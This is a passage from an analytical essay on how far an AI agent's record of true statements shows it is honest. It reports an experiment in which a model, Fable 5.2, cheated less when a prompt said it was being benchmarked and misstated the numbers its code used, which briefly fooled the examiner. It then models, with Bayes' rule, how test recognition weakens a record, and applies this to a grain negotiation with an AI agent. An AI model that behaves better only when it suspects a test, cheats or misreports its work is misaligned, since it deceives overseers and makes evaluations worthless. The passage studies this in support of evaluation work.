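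These percentages don't show whether the model behaved better or worse because it suspected a test. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. If a model noticed every test but behaved as it would have otherwise, its test record would still be informative. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks for this consistency and adds that it is prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real".

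A small experiment suggests that Fable 5.2 doesn't always meet this standard. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), another LessWrong contributor, gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment tested one added line in one artificial environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The line might also have reminded the model to follow the rules, whether or not it had previously thought the task was real.

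The same work shows how an examiner can mistake a lie for a clean result. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs across the whole benchmark, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In some of the runs flagged as cheating, Fable 5.2 claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. On first reading, peralice thought the grader had flagged these runs in error, because the model's account of its solutions seemed honest.

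A record of true statements can be much weaker evidence of honesty if a strategic agent can recognise tests. Suppose a receiver starts with a 0.2 probability that an agent is honest, and expects a strategic agent to lie in half the tests it doesn't recognise. If a strategic agent never recognises tests, then by Bayes' rule ten true statements raise the probability that the agent is honest to 0.996. If it recognises nine tests in ten and tells the truth in those, it lies in only 5 per cent of tests overall, and ten true statements raise the probability to 0.29.

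More tests would help in that case, but only because the agent still fails to recognise some of them. If it recognised every test, its reputation would stay at 0.2 however many it passed. Evidence from real use avoids this problem if someone later checks what the agent said, though such evidence is still limited when the stakes are low.

### What the miller would need to find out

Suppose the merchant now uses an AI agent to negotiate. The agent has a registered name and a record of fifty-two accurate moisture reports, and it announces that it can't accept less than 300 a tonne.

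The miller would first need to know who operates the agent, what other names that operator has used and what happened to them. If the operator has abandoned several agents after disputes, the current record is a selected sample. The miller would also want to know whether other copies of the agent are making similar claims this week, and whether those copies' counterparts will find out if this claim proves false.

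The miller should check the dates next. If the operator changed the model or its instructions after the fortieth report, the miller should rely mainly on the last twelve. Even a modest chance that the agent's type has changed can change what the receiver should do. With the payoffs from the patent dispute, and honest senders bound 10 per cent of the time, the receiver should give way only if the sender's reputation is above 0.86. An agent with a reputation of 0.9 meets that threshold. But if an update has a 10 per cent chance of turning an honest agent strategic, and the same chance of turning a strategic one honest, the agent's reputation falls to 0.82 and the receiver should refuse.

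The reports also differ in value. The miller would need to know which ones someone independent had checked, and whether the agent could tell in advance that a check was coming. The agent could always tell with the moisture reports, because the miller was about to grind the grain.

Finally, the miller would need to know what the agent means by "can't". Its instructions may forbid a price below 300, which would make the announcement honest. But the merchant, who operates the agent, may be able to rewrite those instructions in a minute or start another instance without them. An honest announcement therefore doesn't show that the merchant is bound, and the agent may not know whether the merchant would relent. The miller needs evidence about the merchant, such as confirmation from an independent party that the merchant can't change the limit or sell through another agent before the negotiation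 ends.
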